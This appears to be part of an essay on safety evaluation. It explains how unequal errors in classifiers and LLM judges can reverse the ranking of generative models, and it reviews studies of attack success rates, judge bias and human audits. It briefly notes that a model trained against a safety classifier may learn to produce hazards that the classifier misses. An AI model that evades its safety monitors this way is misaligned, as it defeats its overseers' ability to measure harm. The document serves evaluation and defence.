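Stein, Cresswell and colleagues (2023) compared 41 generators in *Exposing flaws of generative model evaluation metrics*. More than 1,000 paid participants tried to tell real images from generated ones, giving 207,000 responses. Diffusion models fooled people most often on three of the four datasets and did about as well as GANs on the fourth, yet FID often ranked GANs ahead of diffusion models. Replacing FID's Inception-V3 network with DINOv2 resolved the disagreement with the human ranking.

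That is good evidence that the choice of scoring network can reverse the order of real generators, but weaker evidence that DINOv2 is the right choice elsewhere, because Stein and colleagues chose it partly because it agreed with these same human judgments. Both studies assess the realism of whole sets of images. A distance between whole sets would barely change if one image in 10,000 were hazardous, so neither study measures how often a rare hazard would be missed.

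### Classifiers that change or meet unfamiliar outputs

Researchers often measure the toxicity of language models with Perspective API, a commercial service that its operators retrain from time to time. *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (2023) examined how this retraining affected published comparisons and found that it could seriously harm reproducibility and the assessment of model risk. The paper advised caution about like-for-like comparisons between studies.

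The reversal condition also applies when two models are scored with different versions of the classifier. Suppose an older version catches half of all toxic outputs and a newer one catches 90 percent. A model scored with the older version could produce up to 1.8 times as many toxic outputs as one scored with the newer version and still look safer. An evaluator can avoid this by storing the outputs and rescoring them all with a single version.

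A classifier can also be less accurate on outputs unlike those it was trained on. *UnsafeBench* (2024) tested image safety classifiers on 10,000 human-labelled images from LAION-5B, a large collection of mostly real images, and Lexica, a gallery of AI-generated ones. The generated images tended to be noisier and more complex than the real ones, and their content also differed. A classifier might therefore miss unsafe images more often when they come from a generator with a distinctive artificial style than when they come from one that imitates photographs. But *UnsafeBench* evaluates classifiers, and a difference between real and generated images does not show that two generators would change places in a ranking.

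### Attack success rates in 2026

People who test language models for misuse often report an attack success rate, the share of harmful requests for which an attack gets a response that a judge classifies as harmful. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (March 2026) compared such rates with human labels for five kinds of attack on four open models, using 100 requests from HarmBench. People labelled 6,642 of the responses that one judge had already classified as harmful.

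On the smallest model, Gemma-3-1B, the Best-of-N attack had the highest reported success rate. It had the lowest after each attack's rate was multiplied by the judge's precision, the share of flagged responses that people confirmed as harmful. Best-of-N makes up to 10,000 attempts at each request and needs only one flagged response to count as a success, so even rare false alarms can make it appear to work.

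This reversal is between attacks on one model, not between generators, and the corrected order may also be wrong. Multiplying by precision removes false alarms and leaves roughly sπ, so the ranking still depends on the judge being similarly sensitive to each attack's harmful responses. People labelled only the flagged responses, so the study can't estimate how many harmful ones the judge missed.

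The study also tested four other judges and found their accuracy close to chance. They would do better on ordinary outputs, because the first judge had already labeled every response in the test as harmful, which excluded most of the plain refusals that are easy to label. The paper's figures are also inconsistent. It describes 1,437 harmful responses as 78 percent of the sample, but they would be 22 percent of 6,642.

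In that study, the judges' accuracy varied between models. For unaltered requests, the HarmBench judge correctly classified 45 percent of the selected responses from Llama-3.1-8B and 58 percent of those from Gemma-27B.

#### Equal accuracy with unequal errors

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) explain in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that a judge can distort the comparison between two systems even when it is equally accurate on both. In their example, the systems each comply with half of all harmful requests and the judge is 80 percent accurate on both, but the measured compliance rates are 46 and 60 percent.

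These figures imply that the judge catches 76 percent of the first system's harmful responses and wrongly flags 16 percent of its harmless ones. For the second system, the rates are 90 and 30 percent. If those error rates stayed the same, the first system would have to comply with 73 percent of harmful requests to look as unsafe as the second does when it complies with 50 percent.

Chouldechova and colleagues cite earlier research reporting that Claude 2.1 had an unusual way of responding safely, which two different judges often mistook for harmful behaviour. The judges rarely made this mistake with other models, so it would have made Claude 2.1 look less safe in a comparison. Chouldechova and colleagues also cite evidence that measured success rates fall as responses get longer, possibly because the judge's errors depend on length. Neither case is a confirmed reversal in the ranking of two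 generators.

Some errors come from the test questions. Chouldechova and colleagues examined a published set of 160 supposedly harmful requests, one of which asked for tips on using adult dating apps. In their view, complying would clearly violate OpenAI's policy for only one of the ten requests about political activities. A judge that counts every answer to such questions as harmful will penalise the more helpful model, even if neither model does anything dangerous.

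#### Differences between judges

*Toward robust LLM-based judges*, by Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), tests judges of answer quality for 12 kinds of bias, including preferences for longer answers, confident wording, citations and attractive formatting. The benchmark adds these features to worse answers and checks whether the judge changes its preference. It tests judges rather than generators, but it suggests how two generators with different writing styles could receive different error rates from the same judge.

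Using different judges for different generators is riskier still. *Same Attack, Different Judge* (Li, Huang and colleagues, October 2026) compared a new commercial judge called JEV with several language-model judges. JEV flagged 27 percent of benign requests, compared with 9 to 17 percent for the language-model judges. It detected 62 percent of phishing emails, while three GLM judges detected 77 to 81 percent. Each test had 100 cases, and the benign requests deliberately resembled harmful ones, so the rates may be different in ordinary use. The ranking of the judges also changed with the task, so the best judge for one hazard may not be the best for another.

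This study ranks judges, but its figures also show how a ranking of generators could be wrong. Suppose an evaluator used JEV to count phishing emails from generator A and a GLM judge to count those from generator B. Even after people removed all the false alarms, A could produce 24 to 31 percent more phishing emails than B and still appear no worse.

### A reversal between two language models

The clearest reversal between two generators in this literature concerns correct answers rather than hazards. Fiedler compared the accuracy of Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B on biology exam questions with known answers. Gemma was more accurate by 4.8 percentage points. The table shows the difference according to the judge Mistral Large, with several of the corrections used for hazard rates:

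| Estimate of Gemma's lead | Percentage points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| True difference | +4.8 | |
| Judge's labels without correction | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Rogan–Gladen with shared error rates | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Rogan–Gladen with separate error rates | −0.2 | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| PPI++ with separate human labels | +14.9 | +5.9 to +23.7 |

The uncorrected labels put the wrong model first, and the correction with shared error rates made the mistake worse. This follows from the formula. When both generators share the same s and f, the difference between their corrected rates is

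(r_A − f)/(s − f) − (r_B − f)/(s − f) = (r_A − r_B)/(s − f).

As long as s is greater than f, this correction can widen the measured gap but cannot change its sign. In Fiedler's test it widened the gap by a factor of about 2.6, which matches the judge's J (s − f) of 0.38 on Qwen's answers. The earlier J of 0.09 was for Gemma's answers.

Using separate error rates for each model removed the confident but wrong ranking, but made the interval too wide to be useful. PPI++ ranked the right model first, although it overestimated that model's lead. A second judge, Gemma 4 31B, also ranked the wrong model first, both before correction and after correction with shared error rates.

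Correct answers are common, so this example does not show how often rankings reverse when the hazard is rare. None of the studies described here shows two generators swapping ranks at a hazard rate near one in 10,000. Confirming such a reversal would require people to label a very large sample from both generators, including outputs the classifier did not flag.

### The case for a shared classifier

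Despite these failures, the same classifier is still worth using for both generators. If its sensitivity s and false-positive rate f are the same for each, and s exceeds f, the generator with the higher hazard rate will also have the higher flagged rate, apart from sampling error. This holds even if both flagged rates are far from the true hazard rates, and the evaluator doesn't have to estimate s or f to get the order right. A shared classifier also applies the same definition of a hazard to both generators.

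Equal classifier error rates are most plausible when the generators are similar, such as two versions of one model that answer the same prompts in a similar style. But if the developer trained the new version against the classifier, it may have learned to produce hazards that the classifier misses. The classifier's sensitivity could then differ greatly between the two versions, even though their ordinary answers look alike.

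The classifier's errors must also be equal across generators to within the gap that the evaluator wants to detect. For hazard rates of 2 and 1 in 10,000, a difference in false-positive rates of slightly more than 1 in 10,000 can reverse the order. Having people check the flags and remove false alarms makes a shared classifier much more dependable. In this example, the order then holds as long as the classifier is less than twice as sensitive to the safer generator's hazards as to the other's.

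In Fiedler's results on mathematics questions, small errors reversed the ranking of two nearly equal generators. Gemma's true lead was 0.3 percentage points, but the uncorrected labels gave Qwen a lead of 4.6 percentage points, with an interval that excluded zero. The interval for the difference in J included zero, so a test for unequal judging would not have detected a difference.

### Estimating errors separately for each generator

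Chouldechova and colleagues recommend reporting a judge's performance separately for each system under test. In the opening example, 50 known hazards from each generator might be enough to correct the ranking. If the classifier caught 20 of A's and 48 of B's, the 95 percent intervals for its sensitivity would be 26 to 55 percent for A and 86 to 99.5 percent for B. Dividing the measured rates by the limits of these intervals gives about 1.5 to 3.0 hazards per 10,000 for A and 1.0 to 1.1 for B.

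To find 50 representative hazards from each generator, people would have to read about 250,000 random outputs from A and 500,000 from B, and they could then rank the generators by counting the hazards. Separate estimates save work only if the evaluator can find representative hazards with less reading. A less safe variant of each generator could supply them, with importance weights, but only if it fails in the same ways as the original.

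### Blind human audits

Reviewers can find hazards the classifier missed by auditing unflagged outputs. In the opening example, the classifier misses 1.2 hazards per 10,000 outputs from A and 0.05 from B. If reviewers read 50,000 unflagged outputs from each, they would find about six hazards from A and probably none from B. Adding these to the confirmed flags would put the generators in the right order about 99 percent of the time, assuming that the flagged rates are precise and the reviewers make no mistakes. If the classifier missed few hazards from either generator, the audit would find almost nothing, but the ranking would need less correction.

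The reviewers should not know which generator produced an output or whether the classifier flagged it. Otherwise they may look harder for hazards in outputs from the generator they expect to be worse. Hiding the source is not always possible, because some generators have a recognisable style.

Human reviewers have blind spots too. They would probably miss a message hidden in a photo of a cat drawing, and may not know whether a technical answer is dangerous. Rankings may also depend on how harm is defined. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, labellers counted a response as harmful if the model tried to comply, even when its instructions would not work. An evaluator concerned with practical danger might rank the same models differently.

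### Using independent classifiers

Evaluators can add classifiers with different blind spots and have people check anything that at least one of them flags. This raises sensitivity, but the benefit depends on how often the classifiers miss the same hazards. In the filtering example, A has 5 hazards left per million outputs, and B has a measured rate of 1.9 per million. A second classifier must catch more than 38 percent of A's remaining hazards for A to rank as less safe than B. A classifier that catches 95 percent of ordinary hazards would do this if its errors were independent of the filter's. If it caught only 30 percent of the hazards the filter missed, A would still rank as safer.

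Current judges seem to make many of the same mistakes. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, one judge's accuracy fell from 54 percent overall to 17 percent on responses that all the other judges had mislabelled. Agreement among the judges poorly predicted whether they were right, and averaging their scores did not solve the problem. One reason may be that networks with similar training can have similar blind spots, as ResNet-50's results suggest.

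The overlap between the hazards two classifiers flag gives a rough estimate of how many they miss. Suppose people confirm 80 hazards flagged by the first classifier and 60 flagged by the second, with 48 flagged by both. The first caught 48 of the second's 60, or 80 percent, which suggests that its 80 hazards are part of a total of about 100. An evaluator can do this for each generator without reading any unflagged outputs. But hazards that both classifiers miss for the same reason don't appear in either count, so the estimated total is usually too low.

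The developer should reserve at least one classifier and not use it to filter the generator's outputs, select training data, provide rewards or choose between versions. A copy of the training classifier would not be enough, because it would have the same blind spots. Repeated use also weakens this protection. If the developer tests 20 versions with the reserved classifier and releases the one with the lowest score, that classifier has become part of the selection.

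### Reporting when the ranking would change

An evaluator who can't measure the sensitivities can still report how unequal they would have to be to reverse the result. Let m_A and m_B be the measured rates after people have removed the false alarms. If A appears safer, it really is safer only when

s_A/s_B > m_A/m_B.

In the opening example, m_A/m_B is 0.8/0.95, or 0.84. A's apparent lead is real only if the classifier is more than 84 percent as sensitive to A's hazards as to B's, which is a demanding condition when the two generators have different styles. If A's measured rate had been 0.1 per 10,000 instead, the lead would hold unless the classifier were only about a tenth as sensitive to A's hazards as to B's. The evaluator should also allow for sampling error in both measured rates.

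When nobody has checked the flags, the report should also state how large a difference in false-positive rates between the generators would reverse their ranking. Fiedler recommends reporting J and how much it differs between the generators, with an interval for that difference. If J is low or the difference is large, he advises making a weaker claim rather than choosing whichever correction gives the most favourable result.

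When the measured rate is zero, this calculation should use an upper bound instead. Suppose the filtered generator A has no flags in ten million outputs. By the rule of three, s_A π_A is then below 3 in 10 million. If B's true rate is 2 in a million, we can conclude that A is safer only if the classifier catches at least 15 percent of A's remaining hazards. An independent classifier might do so, but the one that filtered A's outputs catches none of those hazards.
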